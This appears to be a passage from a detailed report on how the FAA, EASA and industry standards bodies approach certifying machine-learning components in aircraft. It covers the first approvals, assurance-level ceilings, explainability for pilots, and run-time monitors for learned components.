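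They conclude that the project showed companies can certify machine-learning algorithms under existing processes, which goes somewhat further than the facts they report. They describe an agreement about evidence, which comes before the regulator's finding that the evidence is good enough, and they do not report that the FAA has authorised any equipment containing the network. In October 2025 AOPA, the American association of private pilots and aircraft owners, stated in its article *Daedalean PilotEye* that no regulator had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. That statement may not cover the network, because a DAL D function that only gives advice may not count as safety-critical. It is therefore unclear whether any pilot has used the network on an ordinary flight.

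The case was also about as easy as one involving a learned component can be. Dmitriev and colleagues had argued that DO-178C already accommodates a network at DAL D, and Collins had a conventional algorithm to supply the correct answers. The agreement is good evidence that the issue paper process can handle a neural network, but weak evidence of how the FAA would treat one without a reference algorithm. Outsiders cannot see what accuracy the FAA accepted or how much data it thought sufficient.

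### EASA: special conditions from concept papers

EASA, by contrast, set general objectives first, in its concept papers, and then began to apply them to real projects. A concept paper has no legal force, so the agency applies it to a project through a special condition. EASA reported in 2023 that it was already using its first two concept papers this way.

The text of one such condition, EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, is public. It adds requirements to two rules for small aeroplanes, CS 23.2500 and CS 23.2510, which cover the operation of equipment and the safety of systems. It lists EASA's first concept paper as advisory material, together with the usual standards for systems, software and hardware. EASA did not seek public comment on the condition, reasoning that the public had already had a chance to comment on the technical content. Because the condition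 covers only small aeroplanes, an applicant with an airliner or a helicopter needs an equivalent for that category of aircraft.

For each project, EASA and the applicant also use certification review items, the European counterpart of issue papers, to record which special conditions apply, how the agency interprets them, and how the applicant proposes to comply.

Suppose Collins took the cruise-level network to both agencies. The FAA would start from the existing rule and ask what evidence shows that the network does its job. EASA would start from the same kind of rule but add a condition on trustworthiness, which leads to numbered objectives on data, training, explanation and so on. Collins would know more in advance about what EASA wanted, but it would also have to deal with objectives that contribute little to the safety of so simple a function. EASA intends to limit this burden. In its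 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, it calls proportionality a "cornerstone" and wants the effort to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system.

The two agencies also differ in scope. EASA includes ethics in its framework, covering fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence, while the FAA leaves ethics out of its roadmap except where it affects safety. The FAA gives the example of a system for monitoring pilots' health that works better for some ethnic groups than for others. It treats this as a failure to perform the intended function for all pilots, so a developer would have to correct it under the ordinary safety rules.

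### The first approvals

Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that EASA expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. According to Dubois in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, runway overrun alerting was likely to be approved first and traffic detection second.

The traffic detector PilotEye uses a camera and neural networks from Daedalean to find gliders, drones and other aircraft that do not transmit their position. According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, its partner Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for approval to add the system to existing aircraft, with EASA reviewing the project at the same time. Daedalean dates the FAA's issue paper and EASA's certification review item to April 2022. The companies aimed for DAL C. By June 2025 regulators had completed two of four audits, and AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025)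 reported that certification was expected at the end of that year.

No approval appears to have been announced since. Destinus, a defence company, completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026 for 180 million Swiss francs. In its press release, Destinus (2026) described Daedalean's technologies as "certified" but did not name an approval. It said that work on civil aviation would continue, but the new uses it listed were mostly military. The change of owner may have slowed the project, so its five years are not a reliable measure of how long regulators need.

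Runway overrun alerting went better, and Brazil's civil aviation regulator, ANAC, was the first authority to act. On 29 December 2025 it announced a special condition for AI in aircraft, in connection with a system that the manufacturer Embraer had developed. The Level 1 system warns pilots if the aircraft may not be able to stop on the runway, but does not operate the controls. Embraer used frozen multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, because they calculate quickly and need little memory.

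EASA then approved the system for Embraer's E2 airliners, and Embraer announced the approval on 17 July 2026 (de Vries, 2026, *EASA Certifies Embraer’s Runway Overrun Alert System for the E2 Jet Family*). This is probably EASA's first approval of a learned component in an airliner, but the evidence is indirect. *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (Donald, 2026) mentions "predictive algorithms" but not neural networks. The inference depends on ANAC's description and on the assumption that Embraer did not build a different version for Europe, which would have been odd. If it is correct, the first European approval came about six months later than EASA had expected.

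Embraer's networks, like the cruise-level one, seem to replace a slower conventional calculation, since the company chose them for their speed and small size. Developers can therefore check the networks' answers against that calculation on the ground, whereas for PilotEye people have to establish what each image contains. The Embraer and cruise-level functions have advanced furthest. With so few cases this may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the difficulty of approval depends mainly on whether anyone can check the answers.

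### The European rules in preparation

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Levels 1 and 2). The public had until March 2026 to comment. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses, so the objections were not available in one place either.

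Even after EASA adopts these specifications, they will be too general to be enough on their own, because applicants need to know which ones apply to a flight-deck display, a drone or an air traffic control tool. EASA plans a second proposal that will apply the general framework to each field of aviation, including aerodromes. Until those rules take effect, EASA will probably keep using special conditions and certification review items to approve learned components in aircraft.

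The legal reason for this work is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act classes many safety-related uses of AI as high-risk, and Chapter III, Section 2, sets requirements for them on matters such as risk management, data, records, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements apply to aircraft equipment only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take them into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Section 2, and says it wants the same framework to serve other fields of aviation later.

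A manufacturer of aircraft equipment therefore deals only with EASA, under aviation rules that incorporate the Act's requirements, so changes to the Act's timetable matter less in aviation than elsewhere. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the obligations for AI in regulated products, which were due in August 2027, by up to a year. A postponement changes when makers of lifts or medical devices must comply, but the date for aviation depends on when EASA and the Commission finish their own rules. A later deadline in the Act only reduces the pressure on them to finish quickly.

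EASA's specifications state what a company has to achieve, and the agency was counting on an industry standard to describe how. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency's main concern about the standard was whether it would be ready in time to support the rulemaking.

### The industry standard and its dates

The standard is a single text that SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their joint committee, which dates from 2019, includes manufacturers, universities and regulators. It described the draft to the FAA in August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The standard will cover equipment on aircraft with and without crews, and ground systems for air traffic management. Its first issue is limited to models that do not adapt in service and were trained by supervised learning, meaning on examples with known correct answers. It goes no higher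 than DAL C, or the equivalent grades for ground systems. The committee left information security and human factors for separate documents, so a company could follow the standard fully without considering what the pilot will understand.

The committee kept changes to the existing standards to a minimum. A company does its safety assessment as before, and the hardware and software that carry the finished model remain subject to the standards that already govern them. The new text covers the work between these stages, from the requirements for the ML constituent to the trained and verified model. Although a model's performance is probabilistic, the committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. Engineers set the tolerable error at system level, and a model that stays within it is correct even if some of its answers are wrong. This preserves the existing vocabulary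 but gives a great deal of responsibility to whoever chooses the tolerable error.

Publication of ED-324 has been slow. SAE's first member ballot ended on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE held a public consultation from 1 August to mid-September, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but the annual report that EUROCAE (2026) issued that June still listed ED-324 as under development. By October, the target on the group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, was 31 December 2026. The target for the companion document of worked examples slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to the end of June 2027, so companies may receive the standard six months or more before the examples of how to use it. A second issue of the standard is to cover more techniques,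 such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

### Why nothing above DAL C

EASA's guidance and the draft standard both set the limit at DAL C. EASA's reasons are that operational experience with machine learning is limited and that there is no accepted assurance method for the higher levels. The committee similarly says the limit guards against the uncertainties that come with new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute it more bluntly to a consensus process that has not yet reached agreement on DAL A and B. The FAA's roadmap sets no fixed limit, but the agency wants to start with low-criticality functions and move up as experience grows.

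Whether a network falls within the ceiling depends on the harm its failure could do, so the same network, with the same errors, can be eligible for approval in one use and not in another. EASA would consider Daedalean's landing system as a display for a pilot, at DAL C, but would refuse it as guidance for an aircraft with no pilot in the loop, at DAL A.

The line is not arbitrary. A fleet of 100 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 300,000 flight hours a year. By the formula for failure-free testing, one year without a failure is just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no more than one in 100,000 hours, the limit for major failure conditions. The same fleet would need about 100 years without a failure for hazardous conditions and about 10,000 for catastrophic ones. This assumes that somebody would notice every failure and that future flights resemble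 past ones, and a regulator has to decide before the fleet has flown at all. But service experience can reveal within a few years that a DAL C approval was a mistake, whereas at DAL A it can reveal this only through accidents.

The case for a ceiling on the assurance level of learned components is that they lack both service experience and the readable requirements and code that regulators rely on at the upper levels. Learning assurance is too new for anyone to know how well it substitutes for a readable design.

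The argument against the ceiling is that the DAL measures harm, which is a poor guide to how well anyone can check a component. A small network that developers have checked against a complete table of answers, as Christensen and colleagues did, may have better evidence behind it at DAL A than a camera system has at DAL C, yet a rule based on DAL alone excludes the network and admits the camera system. The ceiling may also lead to more deaths, because it keeps learned components out of functions where a failure kills people, including some that nobody performs well today. EASA accepts that some AI applications offer safety improvements that conventional methods cannot achieve.

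Designers may have a way around the ceiling. SAE's general standard for aircraft systems, ARP4754, allows a component to have a lower assurance level than the function it serves if an independent component protects against its errors. In principle, a learned component at DAL C could contribute to a DAL A function if a conventional component at DAL A did this. It is uncertain how far EASA would accept this approach, since it does not allow a lower level merely because the learned component is part of a larger system. A more basic difficulty, which the FAA raises in its roadmap, is that a designer has to explain why a backup that can guarantee safe performance is not the primary system.

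The ceiling seems right for cameras and other components whose possible inputs nobody can list in full, but too strict for small networks whose correct outputs are known. Regulators could exempt those networks through a special condition, which can be as specific as they like, without waiting for a second issue of the standard. For now, the ceiling matters more to airliners than to small drones, because most drone functions would fall below it if regulators allowed DAL D, as the FAA has suggested.

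### Two systems and duplicated work

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Rule specific to learned components | Apparently none; the FAA expects existing rules to suffice for fixed models | None in force; EASA proposed general specifications in November 2025 |
| Source of a project's criteria | Issue paper, tailored to the project | Special condition and certification review item, based on concept papers |
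| Published guidance | Principles and a plan of work | Numbered objectives with suggested means of compliance |
| Highest level considered | No fixed limit, starting with low criticality | DAL C |
| Human factors | Existing rules on automation, unless AI adds a new risk | Specific provisions in the guidance and the proposed rules |
| Ethics | Only where it affects safety | Part of the framework |
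| Cases so far | Means of compliance agreed for Recommended Cruise Level | Embraer's overrun alerting, approved in July 2026 |
| Reservation about ED-324 | Too much about process, too little about the finished component | Timing, and whether its scope stays broad enough |

Manufacturers sell the same equipment in Europe and the United States. For conventional software they prepare one body of evidence, because EASA and the FAA both accept DO-178C, but the agencies have no such common basis for learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, warn that companies may have to do the certification work twice, and that the cost would probably keep the technology out of aircraft altogether. They have a commercial interest in a single process and give no figures for the cost, but they are right about the duplication. An applicant who has organised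 its evidence around the FAA's six characteristics of a trained model would still have to show EASA how it met each objective on data and training. Until the agencies agree, Bezzecchi and colleagues advise companies to design learned components to meet whichever agency's requirement is stricter.

The regulators have responded mostly by promising to cooperate. In a joint statement, the FAA and EASA agreed to "fully leverage the US-EU Safety Agreement", under which each can rely on the other's findings, and to work together more closely on new technologies. In its roadmap, the FAA commits to identifying common criteria and dealing with differences as they appear. EASA told the Asian and Pacific authorities that it does not expect others to copy its model unchanged, and recommended common questions and terminology instead.

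PilotEye is the only known project in which the European and US regulators have tried reviewing a learned component concurrently from the start. Bas Gouverneur, then Daedalean's chief executive, told AOPA that the two agencies were watching each other's progress so that they would be aligned from the beginning. Concurrent review saves a company the delay of two reviews in sequence, but the agencies can still ask for different evidence.

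A standard that both EASA and the FAA accept would do more, but neither has committed to ED-324. EASA wants it to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems, to address the whole path from requirements to installed model, and to reflect a wide range of industry practice. The FAA's doubts are about the emphasis of the text as a whole, which would be harder to fix with an amendment. If the FAA accepts the standard only with its own supplements, companies will still have to prepare two sets of evidence.

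## Explanations for engineers and explanations for pilots

Engineers and certifiers can spend weeks studying a component before it flies, while a pilot may have a few seconds to decide whether to act on one of its outputs. EASA therefore separates two kinds of explanation. Development explainability is information that lets engineers, certifiers and accident investigators examine how a model produces its results. Operational explainability is understandable, relevant and timely information about those results for the person using them.

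For development explainability, EASA asks applicants in its 2024 concept paper to list everyone other than the operator who needs an explanation, and what each needs it for. The purposes should include strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, finding bias remaining after training, and showing that the model has no unintended behaviour. Some methods explain the model as a whole, for example by finding the images that most strongly activate one part of it. Others explain a single output. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative because they are still being researched. It also treats learning assurance as a precondition for explainability, which is sensible, because explaining how a model reaches its answers is of little use until developers have established that the answers are usually good.

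### A fault seen from both sides

An engineer could find a fault in the toy network for cruising levels this way. A plot of how much the recommended level changes for a slight change in fuel burned would show the rate tripling at five tonnes. The engineer would then check the training data for the reason and find no flights that burned more than five tonnes.

A heat map applies the same idea to an image. For each pixel, software calculates

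sᵢ = |∂y / ∂xᵢ|

which is how far the output y moves when the brightness xᵢ of that pixel changes slightly, and colours the pixel accordingly. (Specialists call this a saliency map, and there are several ways to calculate one.) Suppose that an engineer makes heat maps for Daedalean's landing system, and that in images from one airport the brightest patches lie on a row of hangars beside the runway. The network has apparently learned to locate that runway partly by its hangars, which would explain good results there and poor results elsewhere. The engineer can blank out the hangars and run the images again to check, then collect images from more airports and retrain. Daedalean's team inferred from error figures that its network had memorised features of familiar runways, and a heat map is one way to find out which features.

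The same heat map would be useless to a pilot on final approach. At 70 knots, the aircraft is about 15 seconds from the runway when it reaches the near edge of the system's range. A live map would change six times a second while the pilot should be looking outside. It also wouldn't show whether the guidance is right, because the map can be bright along the runway's edges while the network misjudges their angle. The pilot needs to know whether to follow the guidance or instead fly by eye or go around. Removing the guidance from the display shows the pilot at a glance not to follow it.

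Whether an explanation method suits an operator depends more on the task and the time available than on the method itself. EASA counts maintenance engineers among operators, and one of its use cases is finding damage in X-ray images. An inspector using such a tool might well want a heat map, because it shows where to look and the inspector has time to look there. EASA therefore lets developers reuse engineers' explanation methods for operators where they fit.

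| | Development explainability | Operational explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Engineers, certifiers, accident investigators | Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers |
| Timing | During development, and after an incident | Before, during and after a particular task |
| Content | How the model works, or what drove one output | What an output rests on, and whether to act on it |
| Typical form | Heat maps, plots of sensitivity, recorded data | Training, displays, alerts, confidence indications |
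| Sign of success | Specialists find faults or rule them out | The operator accepts good outputs and rejects bad ones in time |

Investigators also depend on records. EASA wants recording to begin by the time the system starts operating and to capture inputs, outputs and the operator's actions in order. Airborne systems should keep these data in crash-resistant memory. Without these records, investigators could not tell after an accident whether the network produced a bad output or the pilot rejected a good one.

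### What EASA wants the operator to receive

How much explanation the operator should receive depends on the AI Level. At Level 1A, EASA considers existing guidance on flight-deck design sufficient, because it expects such systems to leave the operator's work unchanged. Specific explanations start at Level 1B, where the operator uses the system's output to make a decision. At Level 3A the remote supervisor needs enough information to override the system, and at Level 3B there is no operator to inform.

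The exemption for Level 1A is questionable. EASA's example of that level is an enhanced system for detecting traffic, and a camera-based detector such as PilotEye seems to fit the description. When a detector misses a glider, the display looks the same as when the sky is empty. A pilot who does not know in which light or against which backgrounds the detector tends to miss traffic may search the sky less carefully, which would change the pilot's work.

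From Level 1B, EASA considers an explanation relevant if the operator can use it to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. It suggests including the goal behind the output, the context of the training, the factors considered and their weights, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the source of the data. For Collins's cruise-level network, the goal, the training context and the data source would answer a pilot's questions about turbulence, take-off weight and the age of the wind data.

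The weight of each factor is harder to provide, because a network does not store a single weight for each factor. Developers must estimate it, much as engineers calculate a heat map, and the estimate holds only near the input they made it for. In the toy network, fuel burned counts for 1,000 feet per tonne when four tonnes have been burned and 3,000 feet per tonne when six have.

EASA also asks that explanations be valid (objective EXP-17) but suggests no method for meeting it. This is a serious gap, because an explanation can be clear, prompt and false. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit decision aid from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, which intends the crew to be able to trace the software's reasoning. Such a trace is useful only if the steps displayed are the ones that produced the output. Even a valid explanation can accompany a bad recommendation. "44,000 feet, because the aircraft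 has burned eight tonnes" accurately describes what the toy network does, but the recommendation is 6,000 feet too high. The explanation would be more useful if it added that the training flights burned no more than five tonnes.

EASA asks developers to decide how much detail an explanation needs by considering the task, the situation, the operator's expertise and the operator's general trust in the system. A novice may need more detail, and anyone in a hurry needs less. Trust is a doubtful criterion. EASA reasons that operators who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who do not may ask for more. An operator who trusts a system too much would then get the least information for discovering that. In its concept paper, EASA lists over-reliance first among new sources of error and expects people to follow wrong outputs more often as systems move from Level 1B to 2A and 2B. It would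 be better to base the amount of detail on how well the system is likely to perform in the current conditions.

The timing of an explanation depends on the consequences of the system's action. If a system can lower the undercarriage, the crew should know before it does so, because this affects the aircraft's performance. Information with long-term effects on the flight can come while the system is acting. When there is no time to absorb an explanation, it can come afterwards, and operators should be able to ask for more detail. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for the knowledge from training that pilots use to work out for themselves why the system did something.

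For operation outside the ODD, EASA asks that the system monitor during use whether its inputs are within the stated conditions, whether its outputs are within the expected performance, and whether its confidence in them is high enough. The operator should learn of unsafe conditions in time to take corrective action, much as section 25.1309 already requires. Training has to include a procedure for each kind of result. The landing system's ODD, for instance, requires four kilometres of visibility. If visibility falls to three, the display might remove the guidance, and the crew should already have practised what to do next.

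Training organisations also have a broader duty. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, points to Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which requires staff to have sufficient "AI literacy". A general course could teach pilots what a training set is, but only the manufacturer can tell them whether a particular network's training set included runways at dusk.

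Overriding the system is the operator's last resort. EASA models its objective on the two-person rule, under which one person checks a decision before another carries it out. The system should give the operator enough information, early enough, to double-check or veto what it is about to do. Whether the veto works depends on how long operators take to respond and whether they check the output at all. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds proved wrong. A lone pilot who presses "accept" twenty times a day may not have made the separate calculation that a second pilot might have made. EASA expects ordinary slips to matter more as operators spend more of their time approving outputs.

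At Level 2B the system also checks the operator. Under Objective HF-07, it should be able to detect poor decisions by the operator in a time-critical situation, alert them and help. Voice stress is one suggested sign. This might be useful, since people under stress fixate on one solution. But an operator who is already overloaded would find it hardest to judge whether the system's criticism is wrong.

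EASA notes that the European regulation on air traffic management does not require equipment designers to consider human factors. For pilots, the new objectives extend section 25.1302, but for air traffic controllers there is no equivalent rule to extend.

### The proposed rules, the AI Act and the FAA

EASA told Halldale that its aim for operators in NPA 2025-07 is that they understand a system's limitations and can safely intervene.

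The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, asks for much more in the same article. It wants people to remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work, which would rule out much of Level 2. It also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, including small ones that developers can check against a complete table of answers, so it seems too strict. The association makes a better point about behaviour at the edge of the ODD, where a system may stop answering or may make up an answer without disclosing it. A pilot can notice when an answer is missing but can't tell from the display that one is made up.

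Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act deal with operators, and they apply to aviation only through EASA's rules. The table compares them with EASA's concept paper and the FAA's roadmap.

| | EASA's 2024 objectives | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | FAA roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must understand | The person using the system | The organisation that deploys it, and the people it assigns to oversee it | The pilot |
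| What they must understand | Enough to judge whether an output is appropriate | Capabilities, limitations and how to interpret outputs | Modes, operation and malfunction |
| Explanation of outputs | Specified by content, detail and timing from Level 1B | Enough transparency to use outputs appropriately | A topic for research |
| Intervention | Time and information to check or veto | Power to disregard, reverse or stop | Responsibilities that the designer must set out |
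| Over-reliance | A source of new errors that design should minimise | People must be able to stay aware of it | Existing human-factors principles |

Article 13 relies heavily on instructions for use, which a manufacturer can satisfy with a document. Aviation rules are already stricter, since under section 25.1309 a manual cannot replace a missing alert. Article 14 is closer to what a pilot needs, because it lists abilities that a person must have, such as noticing anomalies and deciding not to use an output. It also calls for people to be able to halt a system in a safe state. Unlike a machine on a factory floor, an aircraft 200 feet above the ground has no such state unless a pilot or another system can take over at once.

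The FAA has no comparable list. It wants to treat problems between people and automation as ordinary human-factors problems unless AI brings a risk that other automation does not. This is reasonable for a fixed network that advises the crew, and it spares manufacturers a second set of rules on displays. But the FAA concedes in its roadmap that a learned component's anomalous behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable" when engineers analyse how it could fail. Instructors cannot teach pilots about a malfunction that the designer cannot identify, so the FAA's demand that pilots understand malfunctions is hardest to meet for these components. This looks like the kind of new risk for which the FAA reserved an exception.

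The FAA and EASA differ most over systems that converse. At Level 2B, EASA wants a system that proposes alternatives, argues for them and responds when the operator rejects them. The FAA wants pilots to understand that they cannot reason or negotiate with a system. Both worry about false expectations. EASA says human-like conversation can lead people to overestimate a system, so it wants the system to provide information about its own capabilities and limitations.

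### An industry standard without the operator

The first issue of the joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, covers certification and leaves out human factors, so it will not settle these questions. A subgroup of the committee, SG8, is responsible for the operator's side and is to write guidance for developing AI that meets end users' needs.

In August 2025, when the main text was in its seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE reported that the subgroup had an approved charter. The subgroup was still only planning to consult EASA, the FAA, Brazil's ANAC and other standards groups, choose use cases, identify human concerns, and then analyse what kind of assurance could address them. It had not reported any guidance or given a date for any.

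One argument for dividing the work is that human-factors specialists evaluate a flight deck as a whole, and section 25.1302 already applies to equipment whatever technology it uses. Adding the subject to the standard would probably also have delayed it further. But during training, developers already make some choices that affect operators. Daedalean's network could output its uncertainty only because the training procedure included it. A company that follows the standard but learns after verifying its model that pilots need a confidence indication may have to train and verify the model again.

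### Do pilots need to know that a component is learned?

Both regulators assume that operators need some understanding of a system in order to oversee it. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. For some functions, safety depends on the operator rejecting a component's bad outputs or overriding its bad actions.
2. To do this, the operator must be able to tell a bad output from a good one while there is still time to act.
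3. Some bad outputs come without an alert and with a high stated confidence.
4. An operator can recognise such an output only by comparing it with independent evidence, or by knowing that the component often errs in the present circumstances.
5. Independent evidence is sometimes unavailable, or takes too long to use.
6. In those cases, the operator has to know in which circumstances the component errs.

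The argument is valid, but it covers fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suggest. Premise 1 is false for Level 3B systems and for functions whose errors the rest of the design absorbs. Whether Premise 5 is true depends on the function. A pilot who uses the landing system in daylight can compare its guidance with the runway ahead, while a remote supervisor of several drones may see only what the system shows. The conclusion concerns only behaviour, so it does not require a pilot to know about weights or training procedures.

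At the 2025 panel covered by Evans, Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace took a different view, saying that pilots care only that a component works and alerts them if it fails, whether or not it is a neural network. Ford said Collins verifies each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however it is implemented. On the engineering side, Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation said that layers of hardware and software around the model should detect and isolate faults, so that when the model fails the aircraft alerts the pilot and falls back to a safe mode.

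Much of this is persuasive. Pilots follow ACAS X without being able to derive its advice. The words "neural network" on a data sheet don't show how accurate a component is or where its limits lie, so the label alone is of no use to a pilot. It might even do harm if it leads one pilot to distrust a good function and another to assume a poor one is intelligent.

Ford's view, however, assumes that a component either works or fails and triggers an alert. The requirement for a learned component may permit some errors, so the component can meet its requirement and still give a wrong answer. For example, after burning six tonnes of fuel, the toy network recommends 38,000 feet when the right level is 36,000. The hardware is sound, the input lies within the stated range of zero to eight tonnes, and 38,000 feet is an ordinary altitude. A pilot who has been promised an alert on failure has no reason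 to hesitate unless they also know that the training flights burned no more than five tonnes.

The lack of an alert is still evidence, but its value varies with conditions. Let e be the share of approaches on which a landing system's guidance is wrong, and c the share of those errors that a monitor catches. If the monitor never objects to good guidance, the chance that guidance is wrong when there is no alert is

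e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine-learned landing system is wrong 1% of the time in ordinary daylight, and that its monitor catches 90% of the errors and raises no false alarms. When the monitor gives no warning, the chance that the system is wrong is about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that at an unfamiliar runway in fading light the system is wrong 20% of the time, and that the monitor, developed with the same images as the system, catches only half of the errors. The chance is then 1 in 9. The display looks the same on both approaches, so only a pilot who knows which conditions make the system less reliable can tell that the second approach needs far more checking.

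This favours the argument from understanding over Ford's position, but only where somebody has identified the bad conditions, and often nobody has. In Daedalean's flight tests, its system locked on to the wrong object on two approaches in fading light, and the company could hardly have warned pilots about this in a manual beforehand. Alerts and training don't help with an error that no one has foreseen, so premise 4 leaves only independent evidence. On those approaches, that evidence was the view through the window. Where a design provides no such evidence, the safety assessment should not rely on the operator to catch unforeseen errors.

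Unforeseen errors are also the best reason to tell pilots that a component is learned. Pilots are used to manuals in which the engineers who wrote a function list its limitations and can explain each one. The list for a camera system trained on examples is less complete, because its developers may not know every circumstance in which it errs. Like MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, this is a fact about a system's internal workings that would change what a sensible pilot does, because it is a reason to keep checking the system even within its stated limits.

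Pilots learn from experience how a system behaves, and a retrained version may behave differently. They should also know when a system has been retrained and roughly what changed.

Neither reason applies strongly to a small network that developers have checked against a complete table of correct answers. The network's limits are as well known as the table's, so Ford is right in this case that the pilot has no use for the information. For cameras and other components that nobody can check across their whole range, manufacturers should tell pilots that the function is learned and explain what that implies, because the label alone would leave each pilot to guess.

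## Detecting when a learned component is outside its limits

Nobody can list in advance every circumstance in which a camera network errs, but separate software, called a run-time monitor, can check the network while it works. The monitor triggers a fallback or an alert when the network goes outside set limits. The fallback can count towards certification because it limits the harm from a bad output. Operators can also understand the system better with the alert, because it gives them current information that isn't in any manual.

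EASA's 2024 concept paper distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component from the wider operational domain of the whole system. When an input falls outside the ODD but inside the wider domain, EASA expects the applicant to provide functions that maintain the intended behaviour. Outside the wider domain, the system cannot do its job, and alerts and procedures have to keep the flight safe. Suppose Daedalean's landing system is used when the sun is 3° above the horizon, below the 5° limit of its ODD. If the aircraft also has a radio landing aid, the system can switch to it and inform the pilot. If not, the system should remove its guidance, and the pilot has to fly by eye or go around.

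### How run-time assurance works

Engineers call the combination of monitor and fallback run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International published a standard for it in 2017, F3269, and revised it in 2021. It covers drones that contain "complex functions", meaning functions too complicated to verify by ordinary methods. The design works as follows:

1. The learned component computes an output, such as a steering command, and normally controls the function.
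2. A monitor compares the component's inputs, its outputs or the state of the aircraft with fixed limits.
3. A conventional backup stands ready with a simpler action that is known to be safe, such as stopping.
4. A switch passes on the component's output while the monitor finds no violation, and the backup's output otherwise.
5. A further rule determines when the component may take control again.

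Engineers verify everything except the learned component by conventional means. The component may still behave unexpectedly, but the surrounding parts limit the effect on the aircraft. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) considers this the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks directly. It also points out that the complex function being monitored can be a person. Auto GCAS, an automatic system without machine learning that keeps military aircraft from hitting the ground, monitors the pilot's flying and takes over when a collision is near.

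Run-time assurance might also make updates cheaper. Cofer (2020) explained in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the ASTM committee hoped the FAA would let manufacturers improve a complex function without recertifying the drone, provided the monitor and architecture met the standard. A company could then retrain its network more often. Cofer also questioned whether engineers can always find a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network.

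### Two experiments with taxiing aircraft

Collins Aerospace tried the design on a network that steered an aircraft along a taxiway. The network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance. One added up GPS velocity readings, one searched the image for the painted line with ordinary software, and one added up accelerations from inertial sensors. A selector chose the monitor with the highest confidence, and a "contingency manager" then ordered the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt.

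The switching rule has to act while the aircraft still has room to stop. Suppose, with invented braking figures, that the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and that the monitor's estimate may be wrong by 1.5 metres. The aircraft moves at 10 metres per second, points 5° away from the line, reacts after one second and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 35 metres before stopping and drifts about 3 metres sideways, so the monitor has to command a stop at 8 − 1.5 − 3 = 3.5 metres from the line. At half the speed, the drift is about 1 metre and the command can wait until 5.5 metres. Slowing the aircraft first therefore gives the network time to recover and avoids some unnecessary stops, which are themselves dangerous on a runway.

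Collins created a known defect by training the network only on morning images, then ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The demonstration is evidence that the mechanism works, but Cofer reports no failure rates, so it does not show how often the mechanism would fail.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) published numbers for an experimental Boeing network called TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. Their monitor used rules from earlier work that linked certain patterns of neuron values in the network to errors of more than one metre in position or 5° in heading, and it rejected any image that produced such a pattern. To simplify the analysis, they sorted positions into five classes and headings into three.

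| | All images | Images that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 11,108 | 9,125 (82.1%) |
| Correct position class | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading class | 70.0% | 76.0% |

The improvement is modest. By the published counts, the network put 3,333 images in the wrong heading class, and the monitor rejected 1,143 of them, about a third. It also rejected 840 images that the network had put in the right heading class, though the network may have got the position wrong for some of those.

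When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of consecutive failures it aborts. If each check has an independent 17.9% chance of failing, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.6%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the monitor made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, and that aborts would be rare. But they assumed that the mix of images stays the same. This assumption excludes changes like the afternoon light that made the network fail at Collins, and a monitor matters most when conditions change.

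### What a monitor can check

A monitor can check whether the input lies in the operational design domain (ODD), whether the output is plausible, or whether the aircraft is still in a safe state. Conventional methods can verify some of these checks more fully than others.

| Check | Example | Can conventional methods verify it? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input in the ODD | Height of the sun, calculated from time and position | Yes for a few numbers, but not for the content of an image | Wrong answers to inputs inside the limits |
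| Plausible output | Estimated position agrees with GPS | Yes, if the rule or the second estimate is conventional | Wrong answers that look normal |
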